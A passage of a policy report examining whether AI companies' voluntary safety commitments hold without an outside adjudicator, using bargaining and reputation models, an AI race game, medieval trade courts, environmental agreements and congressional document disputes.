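# Do Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Hold Without an Outside Adjudicator?

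## What AI companies promise, and who could rule that a promise was broken

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build advanced AI models. They promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, tell governments and the public what they find and, in some cases, stop work on a model they cannot make safe. The first large set dates from July 2023, when the White House announced promises from seven American firms. Soon afterwards, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear how much force such promises would have without legislation to back them. Some binding law now exists, chiefly in the European Union and California. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six oversight arrangements, treats voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually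 operates on the most capable AI systems.

It is much less settled what happens when a company breaks a voluntary commitment. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the latest agreement of this kind. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed for AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He also thought that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially while calls for regulation grow louder. These remarks are compatible, because a promise can influence a company even without a judge to enforce it. The hard part is to say how much influence it has, and when it stops working.

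### The promises, 2023 to 2026

Four sets of AI promises matter here:

- July 2023: in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies make eight promises, meant to last until comparable regulation takes effect.
- September 2023 onwards: companies publish safety frameworks of their own, twelve by December 2025 on the count of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
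- May 2024: sixteen organisations agree to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which include a promise to publish such frameworks.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the six company leaders sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

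A safety framework is a company's published policy that names dangerous capability levels and states what the company will do when a model reaches them. Much of it takes an if-then form. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that must add stronger security, limits on use and live monitoring if it finds that its model can meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The strictest version is a promise to halt. METR counts nine frameworks with conditions for stopping a model's release and eight with conditions for stopping its development.

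*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework. The criteria are also demanding and come from much older industries. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a good part of the shortfall probably comes from companies' choices rather than the youth of the field.

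### Finding a breach and making it costly

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required a company to make, though the law may still be able to enforce it. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce the 2023 promises. That is possible but far from assured. One route is the agency's power over deceptive practices. The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research group, notes in comments on a proposed FTC statement that liability for deception ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It is not obvious that consumers rely on a pledge to check whether unreleased models could help with bioweapons.

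The FTC would be acting there as an external adjudicator, a body outside the company with recognised authority to decide whether the company broke its promise. Courts and arbitrators are the other usual candidates. Newspapers and research groups lack this authority, however good their evidence. A company accused of a breach can answer that the accuser has misread the text, and the dispute stays unresolved unless somebody has the authority to decide which reading is right.

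An adjudicator is credible if it is likely enough to act, and effective enough when it does, that the parties plan around it. A court that takes six years to hear a dispute over a model sold for only six months would not be credible, whatever its formal powers. Likewise, a minister's threat of new legislation is credible if companies change their plans when they hear it.

An adjudicator does two separate jobs: establishing that a breach occurred (the finding) and imposing consequences for it (the penalty). Rost uses three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and some body must be able to impose consequences. The first two serve the finding, and the third is the penalty. Rost judges that none of the three works for the AI companies' voluntary commitments. Rost presents this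 as one analyst's rating, but it is hard to see what evidence would overturn the rating about penalties.

In nuclear inspection, finding a violation doesn't guarantee a prompt penalty. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to count centrifuges and test for traces of nuclear material, and its governing board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. But the board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations, and the Security Council's permanent members can veto action against their allies. Rost still rates the regime "strong" on accountability, which seems generous if a penalty has to come soon enough to influence a country's decisions.

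California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues write that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Signatories to the 2026 accord agreed to work with an "independent external auditor", who might well discover that a company's controls do not work, but AFP reports no stated mechanism for holding a company liable. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither includes a penalty.

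### Five ways for a promise to fail

A commitment holds when the company does what it promised, in the sense the words had when it made the promise, and outsiders can check whether it did. The third condition matters because the point of a public promise about a dangerous technology is to let other people rely on it, and they cannot rely on a promise they have no way to check.

Take an invented company, Brackwater, which promises that outside biologists will test every new model for help with weapons before release. It can fail in at least five ways:

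- It never carries out the promise. Brackwater releases two models and hires no biologists.
- It carries out the promise in a way that nobody can check. Brackwater announces that outside experts ran the tests, and publishes no names, dates or results.
- It reinterprets the promise. Brackwater describes its next release as an "update" to an old model, so that no test of a "new model" is due.
- It rewrites the promise. A week before a launch, Brackwater edits its policy to require testing "where appropriate", and then complies with the new wording.
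- It openly abandons the promise. Brackwater announces that its competitors do not test and that it will stop testing too.

Open abandonment, unverifiable claims and reinterpretation call for different remedies. When a company openly abandons a promise, no investigation is needed, only a penalty. When a company claims to have run tests that nobody can check, a heavy fine is useless until someone obtains the records. An adjudicator is most useful when a company reinterprets a promise, because the facts may be public and the dispute entirely over what a phrase means. The White House commitments of 2023 leave room for such disputes. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they name nobody to decide what counts as "overall". Many safety frameworks are worded even more loosely. Stelling and colleagues found phrases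 such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development.

Rewritten commitments are hard to judge, since a company that could never revise its safety policy would be stuck with its early mistakes. At Seoul, the UK and Republic of Korea governments allowed that companies' approaches "may evolve", and the companies promised to explain the changes in public. Tightening a test or replacing a bad one with a better one does not break a promise, but loosening a duty shortly before it would have applied looks much more like breaking one. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of revision they are seeing. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions without clear justification, and note that the lack of change logs makes honest adaptation hard to distinguish from retreat.

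Some apparent successes also deserve little credit. A company can easily keep a promise to do what it already does, and Rugaber and colleagues observe that some of the steps in the 2026 accord are measures the signatories were already taking or had previously promised. A promise to stop work at a certain danger level is untested while every model stays below that level, so the fact that nobody has broken it proves nothing.

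### Four ways to fail a request for information

Finding a breach usually starts with asking the company for information, and the company can obstruct that request as well as break its promise. A regulator might ask Brackwater to provide, within thirty days, all its records of an incident in which a model broke into another firm's computers.

Brackwater might refuse to send anything. It might take eight months to send a complete file, by which time the legislature has voted on the bill that prompted the letter. It might send the forty emails in which engineers repair the fault but omit the three in which they predicted it. Or it might send four pages of generalities about its commitment to safety and its rigorous processes, and include no records.

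A regulator can see at once when a company refuses to answer or answers late, and anyone who reads a vague reply can tell that it is vague. A selective answer is more dangerous because the regulator does not know what information exists and may close the file satisfied.

A company has more reason to comply when a regulator uses compulsory process, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony such as a subpoena, than when it sends a letter asking for them. A company that ignores a subpoena risks a court order and then punishment for defying the court, rather than just the embarrassment of ignoring a letter. A subpoena still depends on someone being willing to go to court to enforce it, so credibility matters here as it does for promises.

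### Why these eight cases

There are eight cases to compare, three from outside AI and five from within it. The outside cases are the disputes between Congress and the president over documents, which courts rarely settle; the attempts by chemical makers and nuclear operators to police their own industries; and an agreement on garment factories in Bangladesh, which companies joined voluntarily and which provided for binding arbitration. The AI cases are the White House and Seoul commitments; the promises to pause development; a dispute under SB 53 over whether OpenAI followed its own rules for its GPT-5.3-Codex model; the requests for information that governments sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026; and the September 2026 accord.

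This report compares these cases because they differ in whether anyone outside could find a breach and whether anyone could punish it. If every case lacked both outside detection and punishment, we couldn't tell which absence caused the failures. The older cases also have a longer record than the AI promises, the oldest of which dates only from 2023.

The older cases are also imperfect guides to AI, because a breach may be harder to find for AI than for factories or reactors, whoever has the authority to look. An inspector can see a locked fire exit, but as Rost points out, an evaluation can only show that an AI model has some capability, not prove that it lacks one.

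The voluntary commitments scored worst of the six arrangements in Rost's comparison, and they combine the most capable AI systems with the weakest institutions. Six cases are too few to show which of those explained the result, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses. Eight cases are hardly better. The Bangladesh agreement differs from the 2026 accord in its arbitration clause, but also in its industry, decade and the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, and any of these could explain a difference in how well companies kept their word.

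A handful of chosen cases also cannot yield a rate of compliance, because disputes attract attention while promises that companies quietly kept leave little trace. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether companies follow their safety frameworks remain limited, with little public information and no standardised external audits, so the figures for a proper count do not exist. Counting known breaches would mislead in any case, because a pledge that nobody checks would show no violations and so look better kept than one that inspectors check diligently.

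## Why promises are kept or broken when no court stands behind them

Nobody has a reliable count of kept and broken AI promises, so it helps to work out when a company would gain by breaking one. Lawyers and economists have studied that problem for decades, mostly outside computing. A well-known starting point is divorce, where most couples never ask a court to decide anything, even though one is always available.

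### Bargaining with a court in the background

Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, thought that probably fewer than 10% of American divorces were contested in court. When a couple agreed, the judge usually just approved the deal, and uncontested hearings in Connecticut took four minutes on average. Mnookin and Kornhauser argued that divorce law still mattered a great deal to these couples, because it gave each spouse "bargaining chips", the entitlements they could get by refusing to settle.

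Suppose the law gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal that left them worse off than that. But a father who wanted more time could offer money for it, and a mother who found full custody exhausting might accept less money in exchange for some rest. They could agree on an arrangement that no judge would have ordered, but within limits set by the judge's likely order.

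Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, shows how to calculate which settlements both sides of a dispute about money would accept. If both sides think a claim worth 100 has a 60% chance of succeeding, and a trial would cost each of them 10, the claimant expects to win 60 and spend 10, so will refuse any offer below 50. The defendant expects to lose 60 and spend 10, so will pay up to 70. Both sides therefore expect to do better with a settlement between 50 and 70 than at trial. Where in that range they settle depends on things like patience and nerve, and Mnookin and Kornhauser conceded that no theory of bargaining could predict it with confidence.

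Shavell shows that the two sides can disagree about their chances and still settle, as long as the claimant's estimate of the expected judgment exceeds the defendant's by no more than their combined trial costs, which here are 20. If the claimant thought the chance of winning was 85% and the defendant still thought it was 60%, the claimant would demand at least 75, the defendant would offer at most 70, and they would go to court. Vague promises make such disagreements more likely, since each side can honestly expect to win. Without a court, vagueness tends to favour whichever side already has what it wants, which in AI is usually the company.

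It is less clear how closely real people follow this logic. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* is mostly an argument about incentives. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, an interview study of a small sample of recently divorced men and women, treats the law's influence on private negotiations as an open question. It hypothesizes that the influence depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they turn to for information. Large companies with legal departments probably follow the logic more closely than divorcing couples do.

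### What happens as the court fades

All of this depends on courts that "stand ready to step from the shadows" (Cooter, Marks and Mnookin, 1982, *Bargaining in the shadow of the law*). Sometimes courts stay out, as when Congress demands documents, the president claims executive privilege and judges avoid ruling on the dispute.

Suppose the chance that the court rules at all falls to 50%, while the claim stays as strong as before and each side must pay its costs either way. The claimant now expects to win 30 in court, or 20 after costs, and the defendant will pay at most 40 to settle. The settlement range therefore drops from 50–70 to 20–40. If the chance of a ruling falls to one in six, the claimant expects to win 10 and spends 10 to get it. Below that point suing loses money, and a defendant who knows this can safely offer nothing. The claimant's bargaining power therefore disappears well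 before the chance of a ruling reaches zero. When there is no chance of a ruling, the defendant concedes only what it has other reasons to concede.

Money already spent can make a weak threat credible. In an example from Shavell (2026), a victim must spend $45,000 on preparation and another $60,000 on the trial to win $100,000, a net loss of $5,000. But once the victim has spent the $45,000, going to trial gains them $40,000, so their threat to do so is credible. The injurer, whose own trial would cost $65,000, would pay up to $165,000 to avoid it, and any settlement above $45,000 leaves the victim better off than if they had never started. For similar reasons, a company probably has more to fear from a regulator that is halfway through an investigation than from one that only has the authority to begin.

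Somebody also has to want to sue. In an example from Shavell's 2003 text, each victim loses $1,000 but a lawsuit costs $3,000, so nobody sues. Injurers could cut the risk of an accident from 10% to 1% by spending $10, but without the threat of a lawsuit they have no reason to. The expected cost to society is $100, whereas with lawsuits it would be $70, including legal fees. Broken AI safety promises look similar. If a company skips a test for bioweapons risks and nothing goes wrong, millions of people have borne a small risk, but none has a loss worth taking to court.

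### A condition for keeping an unenforced promise

Even with no prospect of a lawsuit, a company may keep its word because it wants people to go on trusting it. The following formula is an illustration of that trade-off, with invented numbers. A company keeps its promise if:

g ≤ q(F + rδ/(1 − δ))

The company gains g by breaking the promise, and q is the chance that a breach is recognised, meaning that the people whose trust matters learn what happened and accept that it was a breach. F is the penalty, r is what being trusted is worth in each period, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the company puts on the next period relative to this one. To the company today, being trusted next period is worth rδ, the period after that rδ², and so on, for a total of rδ/(1 − δ). The formula assumes that a recognised breach destroys trust permanently.

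Suppose Brackwater, the invented company that promised to have outside biologists test every new model, would gain 30 by skipping the tests and launching early. If trust is worth 5 per period and δ is 0.9, its future trust is worth 5 × 0.9/0.1, or 45.

| Chance of recognition (q) | Penalty (F) | Expected loss from a breach | Gain from a breach (g) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 30 | Keeps the promise |
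| 0.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 30 | Breaks it |
| 0.5 | 20 | 32.5 | 30 | Keeps it |
| 0.1 | 20 | 6.5 | 30 | Breaks it |

In the top row, Brackwater keeps its promise although nobody can fine it, because others would certainly recognize a breach and then stop trusting the company. With these numbers and no penalty, Brackwater keeps its promise whenever the chance of recognition is at least two in three. This is a good reason not to dismiss an auditor who can publish findings but cannot punish anyone.

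A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance that a broken promise is recognized, unless that chance is zero. With a 50% chance of recognition, a penalty of 15 would be enough to keep Brackwater honest. With a 10% chance, it would have to be 255. A company can also lower the chance of recognition without hiding anything. If Brackwater calls its next release an "update" and half its audience accepts the label, it is protected about as well as if it had hidden the missing tests from that half.

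The weakest part of the argument is r, the value of being trusted in each period. If Brackwater's customers buy its model because it writes good code, and don't care whether it can be trusted on biology, then that trust is worth almost nothing to the company and even a perfectly accurate finding changes little. Governments, employees and insurers may care more than customers do, but that will vary a lot between companies. People may also forget a breach. If trust returned after three periods, Brackwater would lose about 12 instead of 45 from a recognised breach, and it would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught. So findings without penalties work best when the audience cares about the promise and remembers breaches for a long time.

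### Judges who could not make anyone pay

The closest published model is about medieval trade. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked why merchants at the Champagne fairs, which dominated European trade around 1200, would obey a judge who could not seize their goods once they had gone home.

In one model, merchants meet in pairs to trade. If both are honest, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheat earns more than 1 and the honest partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything. No two merchants meet twice, so a victim cannot retaliate directly. If everyone knew everyone else's record, honest trade could still survive, because a cheat's next partner would punish the offence. When merchants know nothing about their partners' pasts, all of them cheat, however much they value the future.

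The judge supplies that information. Before trading, each merchant can pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has ignored an earlier judgment. A merchant who is then cheated can pay a further cost, C, to complain, but only if he asked first. The judge establishes the truth and awards damages, J. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the default, and future partners who ask about him will not deal honestly with him.

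This arrangement keeps everyone honest if:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

f(J) is what paying the damages costs the cheat, α is what he earned by cheating, and the left side is the value of honest trade in all future periods, after the judge's fees. Paying the damages must cost the cheat less than losing that future trade, or he will walk away without paying, but at least as much as he gained by cheating. The award must also cover the victim's cost of complaining. This condition is very close to the one for Brackwater with certain recognition, with α − 1 as the gain from a breach and 1 − Q as the value of being trusted.

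The system can keep traders honest even when cheating is much more profitable. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, and the judge's fee takes a third of each honest profit. Traders still stay honest if δ is at least 0.9. At 0.9, future trades are worth 9 times the profit from one honest trade, or 6 times after fees, which equals the extra gain from cheating.

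But a judge who cannot use force can raise the damages only so far. In that example, a cheat facing damages that cost him more than 6 would do better to leave and never come back. Likewise, a company that can quit a scheme will accept a penalty no larger than what membership is worth to it. A state court does not face this limit, because it can take the money.

The judge in the basic model is also honest and never makes a mistake. When Milgrom and colleagues allowed for a dishonest judge, they found that threats to smear honest merchants can fail, because merchants who expect repeated extortion refuse to pay. They thought it would be much harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real unpaid judgment, since both the judge and the cheat gain from the secret. An auditor paid by a client who wants a clean report faces a similar temptation.

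The mathematical model by Milgrom and colleagues shows that judges without coercive power could sustain honest trade, but the Champagne fairs are poor evidence that such judges ever did. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that researchers have doubted whether the merchants' common legal code existed. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that a merchant caught cheating while still at the fair could be jailed, so the fairs had some coercive enforcement.

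Stewart Macaulay interviewed business people and lawyers in Wisconsin for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) and found that firms often settled disputes with little reference to the contract and rarely sued, partly because they wanted to keep trading with each other. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), Lisa Bernstein described New York diamond dealers who took disputes to their own club's arbitrators. A dealer who ignored a ruling risked losing the trust of diamond exchanges around the world. In both cases, though, courts remained a last resort. The buyers were also experts who could tell when a shipment was late or a stone was flawed, whereas very few of an AI company's customers could tell whether it had tested a model properly.

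People who can't use a court can also protect themselves by dividing a promise into small steps. Mnookin and Kornhauser borrow an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people who distrust each other would each give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays first risks being cheated, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. Divorced parents do something similar when the father pays support monthly and the mother allows regular visits, since each can quickly retaliate if the other stops. In the formula, instalments shrink the gain from any single breach while keeping future cooperation at stake. An AI company could apply this by releasing test results at each stage of development, rather than promising one full report at launch, when the temptation to skip it is greatest.

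### The threat of a law

A company may also fear that lawmakers will impose binding rules if it breaks its promise. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled this threat for pollution. In their model, a regulator negotiates with a single firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut, and the firm takes part because legislation might follow if it refuses.

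If a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, the firm expects to lose 40 by refusing to negotiate, so it will accept voluntary measures that cost up to 40. If the chance of a law falls to 5%, it will accept measures that cost only up to 5. The regulator may be happy to deal as well, because voluntary agreements can be more flexible and cheaper to run, as Segerson and Miceli (1997) point out in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. This is the same settlement range as before, with a legislature in place of the court. We therefore can't infer much about what a voluntary agreement achieves from the fact that it exists, since a weak threat of legislation can still produce a weak agreement.

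Segerson and Wu (2006) describe Segerson and Miceli as focusing on the size of the cut that the two sides agree on. Keeping the agreement is a separate problem. If lawmakers lose interest after the firm signs, the threat that led it to sign no longer pushes it to comply. The threat keeps working only if somebody notices a breach and the legislature is willing to take the subject up again, possibly years later and with different members.

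Companies can also influence how likely legislation is. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, models the threat of legislation as the outcome of a contest between green and polluter lobbies, and finds that an agreement that improves on legislation always emerges. In Glachant (2004), where the agreement is not legally binding and the polluter lobbies Congress, a voluntary agreement never achieves the best outcome for society. It can still be better than the law Congress would otherwise have passed, because lobbying distorts the law too. AI commitments, it seems, should also be compared with the statute that would actually pass, since a weak commitment may be better than that statute even if it is worse than an ideal one.

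When many firms face the same threat of legislation, each has less reason to keep its promise, because a new law would affect them all, whichever one provoked it. Suppose the law would cost Brackwater 100, and its own breach makes the law 5 percentage points more likely. The threat then adds only 5 to the expected cost of breaking the promise. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry facing an emissions tax if it missed a shared target, and found that a sub-group of firms still had reason to take part, despite the temptation to free-ride. Advanced AI has only a handful of leading developers, so one company's breach may noticeably change the odds of legislation, which should make the threat stronger than in an industry of hundreds.

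*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reports that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. There are good theoretical reasons to agree, but the record of industries that tried to police themselves is a better test than the models.

### A model of the AI race

Medieval merchants could go on trading indefinitely, but AI companies may believe they are racing for one enormous prize. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises in such a race.

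Two companies develop AI in rounds, and each is either safe or unsafe throughout. Safety costs c per round, and an unsafe company moves s times as fast as a safe one. In every round the companies share product income, b, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they split if they tie. If an unsafe company wins or ties, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it earned.

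The researchers mostly use c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps. The last column of the table below gives the average payoff per round, including the prize and a 60% risk of disaster.

| Company | Rival | Product income per round, less safety costs | Value | Average payoff with prize and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1.0 | 51.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
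| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 | 61.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2.0 | 30.8 |

Two safe companies share the prize and average 51 each. An unsafe company racing a safe one wins the whole prize and finishes sooner, so even with a 60% chance of losing everything, it averages 61. Each company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but if both are unsafe, they average only 30.8 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game that Milgrom and colleagues used to model their merchants.

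With these numbers, the dilemma exists only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, both companies would be better off safe, but they drift towards being unsafe. Below it, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones, so cutting corners counts as the better outcome in the model. Above it, companies choose safety without any pressure. Han and colleagues get these results by simulating a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something new.

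They then let companies promise each other to be safe. A promise takes effect only if both companies make it, and nobody can punish a company that declines. A company that promises and then cheats can be slowed by the partner it cheated (peer punishment) or by an outside body such as the European Union (institutional punishment). Peer punishment also slows the punisher, while institutional punishment slows only companies that cheat.

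When companies can make promises, they mostly behave as the researchers want. At low risk, companies that openly decline to promise come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, companies that promise, keep their word and punish cheats dominate, and at higher risks companies act safely without a promise. The pattern is similar when an institution does the punishing. However, some companies that promise and cheat survive when punishing greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares this with punishing every unsafe company, whether or not it had promised anything. Blanket punishment also reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range, but it discourages risk-taking at low risks, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

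This result is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Companies are free not to promise, but those that promise and then cheat face a severe penalty. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe company that isn't punishing anyone. It is hard to see how one AI company could legally do that to another. In one version with peer punishment, the punisher's own speed falls from 1 to zero, so it stops work to slow down a competitor. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could serve as the punishment instead, but in this model that would help only if it slowed the cheat down, for example by driving away staff or investors.

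The model also assumes that a company's partner can see whether the company was safe, so q is 1 in the earlier formula. This removes the problem that outsiders find hardest with real AI promises, which is telling whether a company kept them.

A bigger problem is that the model assumes a disaster harms only the unsafe company, which loses its own winnings. Unsafe development can be collectively better in the model at a disaster risk of, say, 25%, but that result includes only the racing companies' payoffs. If a disaster could also harm the public, society should want safety across a much wider range of risks. It would be a mistake to use the model to argue for leaving low-risk development alone without first asking who would bear the risk.

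### Does a race make promises worthless?

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic about Brackwater but reply that a race changes the numbers. A company that expects the contest to end soon has little reason to care about its reputation afterwards, and the prize makes cheating far more tempting. Suppose the race doubles Brackwater's gain from skipping the tests, from 30 to 60, and cuts δ from 0.9 to 0.7. The value of its future trust then falls from 45 to about 12. Even if everyone were certain to recognise the breach, Brackwater would break its promise unless the penalty were at least 48. With a 50% chance of recognition, the penalty would have to be about 108.

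The objection is largely right about penalties. In a race like this, findings alone will often be too weak to make developers keep their promises, so someone has to be able to impose serious penalties on those who break them.

A short future is a less convincing explanation for broken promises, at least in the model that best supports the argument. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) tested a company that starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. Strategies like this often sustain cooperation when players meet repeatedly, but here it made no difference, even though the race lasts 100 rounds on average, which is plenty of time to retaliate. Retaliation fails because the prize is so large. Two safe companies earn about 100 each from their products over the whole race,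 compared with 5,000 each from the prize. By the time the copying company responds, it has fallen one round behind, which in the model is enough to lose the entire prize.

This affects which penalties would work. The same paper considers a version in which unsafe companies are sometimes caught and lose all their earnings for that round. The results barely change, because one round's earnings are trivial next to the prize. Slowing the unsafe company down does change the results. A fine that a company can pay out of ordinary revenue may therefore have little effect if the company believes it is about to win, while a delayed launch could have a large effect. Han and colleagues also find that helping safe companies move faster can reduce unsafe behaviour without discouraging useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Over most of the range they tested, though, this works no better than punishment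 and often works worse.

It is much less certain that AI development has a single finishing line. If companies expect to sell new models for decades, they have future sales to protect, and no single launch is worth everything to them. Trust could also become more valuable as AI grows more powerful, for instance if governments gave contracts or access to computing power only to companies they trusted. In the racing example, trust would have to be worth about 26 per period, roughly five times as much as before, to keep Brackwater honest without a penalty. That is high but not absurd for a company that needs government permission to operate.

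The formula depends on what the company's leaders believe, so even an imaginary race can weaken promises. Han and colleagues similarly argue in the 2020 paper that people who believe in an AI race may feel obliged to cut corners whether or not the race is real. An executive who is convinced that the next model will decide everything will see little value in being trusted two years from now. But the same executive might well keep the promise if breaking it would delay that model's launch by three months.

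## Congress and the president: document disputes that courts rarely settle

Presidents have claimed a right to withhold papers from Congress since the eighteenth century, and courts have settled very few of these disputes. For decades congressional committees still obtained most of what they pursued, but then, within a few years, they largely stopped succeeding. Committees had no reliable way to enforce their demands in either period, so something other than the courts probably explains much of the change.

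### What Congress can demand and the president can refuse

The Constitution does not mention congressional subpoenas, but in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court held that Congress needs the power to issue them in order to legislate. Nearly all committees can issue subpoenas, and some chairs can do so alone. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Martin, 2026) lists the requirements a subpoena must meet. It must follow the committee's rules, clearly identify what it seeks, allow reasonable time, and serve a valid legislative purpose without going further than that purpose requires. A recipient who thinks a subpoena fails one of these tests often cannot challenge it in court until the House or Senate has held them in contempt.

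Executive privilege is the president's claimed right to withhold certain information from Congress and the courts. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized the privilege but ordered President Nixon to surrender evidence needed for a criminal trial. Judges usually weigh the president's need for secrecy against the other side's need for the information. They give military and diplomatic secrets the most protection, the president's talks with close advisers somewhat less, and ordinary discussions inside agencies the least. Presidents also claim the privilege for open criminal investigations, arguing that legislators who see the files might influence the case.

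A witness who defies a subpoena risks contempt of Congress, which takes three forms:

- Inherent contempt: the House or Senate has its Sergeant at Arms arrest the witness and hold them until they comply. Neither chamber has done this since the 1930s.
- Criminal contempt: under a law of 1857, the chamber refers the witness to a federal prosecutor for an offence that carries up to a year in jail. Complying later does not undo the offence.
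- Civil contempt: the chamber authorises a lawsuit asking a judge to order compliance. A witness who defies the judge then risks punishment by the court.

The prosecutors who would bring a criminal contempt case work for the president. In 1984 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that prosecuting an official for asserting a president's claim of privilege would be unconstitutional, because the threat of prosecution would make such claims too hard to use. A second opinion, in 1986, made this standing policy. Peterson's *Arbitrating Executive Privilege* therefore calls criminal contempt votes symbolic in these disputes, though a committee can still use one to embarrass a president.

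The policy covers only officials who act on the president's claim of executive privilege. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held in former Trump adviser Peter Navarro's case that only the president or an authorised designee may invoke the privilege.

A civil lawsuit doesn't depend on prosecutors, but it is slow. Justice Department lawyers now routinely begin by arguing that Congress has no standing to sue, that no law gives it a right to sue, and that the dispute is a political question courts should not decide. A committee can spend years litigating these points before the court considers the documents.

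### How the two sides usually settle

A negotiation called the accommodation process settles most of these disputes. It begins when a committee writes to an agency to ask for documents. The agency usually sends them, because it does not want to antagonise legislators who may control its budget. If officials think release would do real harm, they withhold some of the papers and offer terms. The two sides then bargain over how many documents the committee will see, whether every member may read them or only the chair and the senior member of the other party, and whether staff may keep copies or must read the papers at the Justice Department.

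If the talks stalled, the committee issued a subpoena. Under a memorandum that President Reagan signed in 1982, officials needed the president's specific authorisation to claim privilege, which made the president personally accountable for the refusal. The committee could respond by voting to hold the official in contempt and sending the matter to the full chamber. At each step, both sides had to decide whether the documents were worth escalating the dispute.

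A pending contempt vote could get documents released even when prosecution was unlikely. In 1996 a House committee was investigating why the Clinton White House had fired its travel staff. The White House produced over 40,000 pages but withheld about 3,000 as privileged. Hours before the full House was due to vote on contempt, it released 1,000 of the withheld pages and an index to the rest. It later let the committee read the remaining pages, on condition that members did not freely copy them.

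Senators had more leverage in 1986, when Reagan nominated William Rehnquist to be chief justice. They wanted memos Rehnquist had written as a Justice Department lawyer under Nixon, but Reagan claimed privilege. The Senate Judiciary Committee declined to advance the nomination without them and received documents in less than five days. Rozell (2023), in *Executive Privilege in an Era of Intensified Polarization*, calls this a model outcome. The senators could say they had won, and the department could say it had released only selected papers.

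### Seven disputes compared

The disputes in the table below are among the best known, which makes them unusually hard ones. Agencies answer most requests without any fight.

| Dispute | What Congress wanted | Main lever | Time taken | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1976–77 | Justice Department letters about national security wiretaps | Subpoena to the company | Over a year | A negotiated settlement |
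| Environmental Protection Agency, 1982–83 | Files on toxic waste clean-ups | Contempt vote and publicity | Under six months | All the documents |
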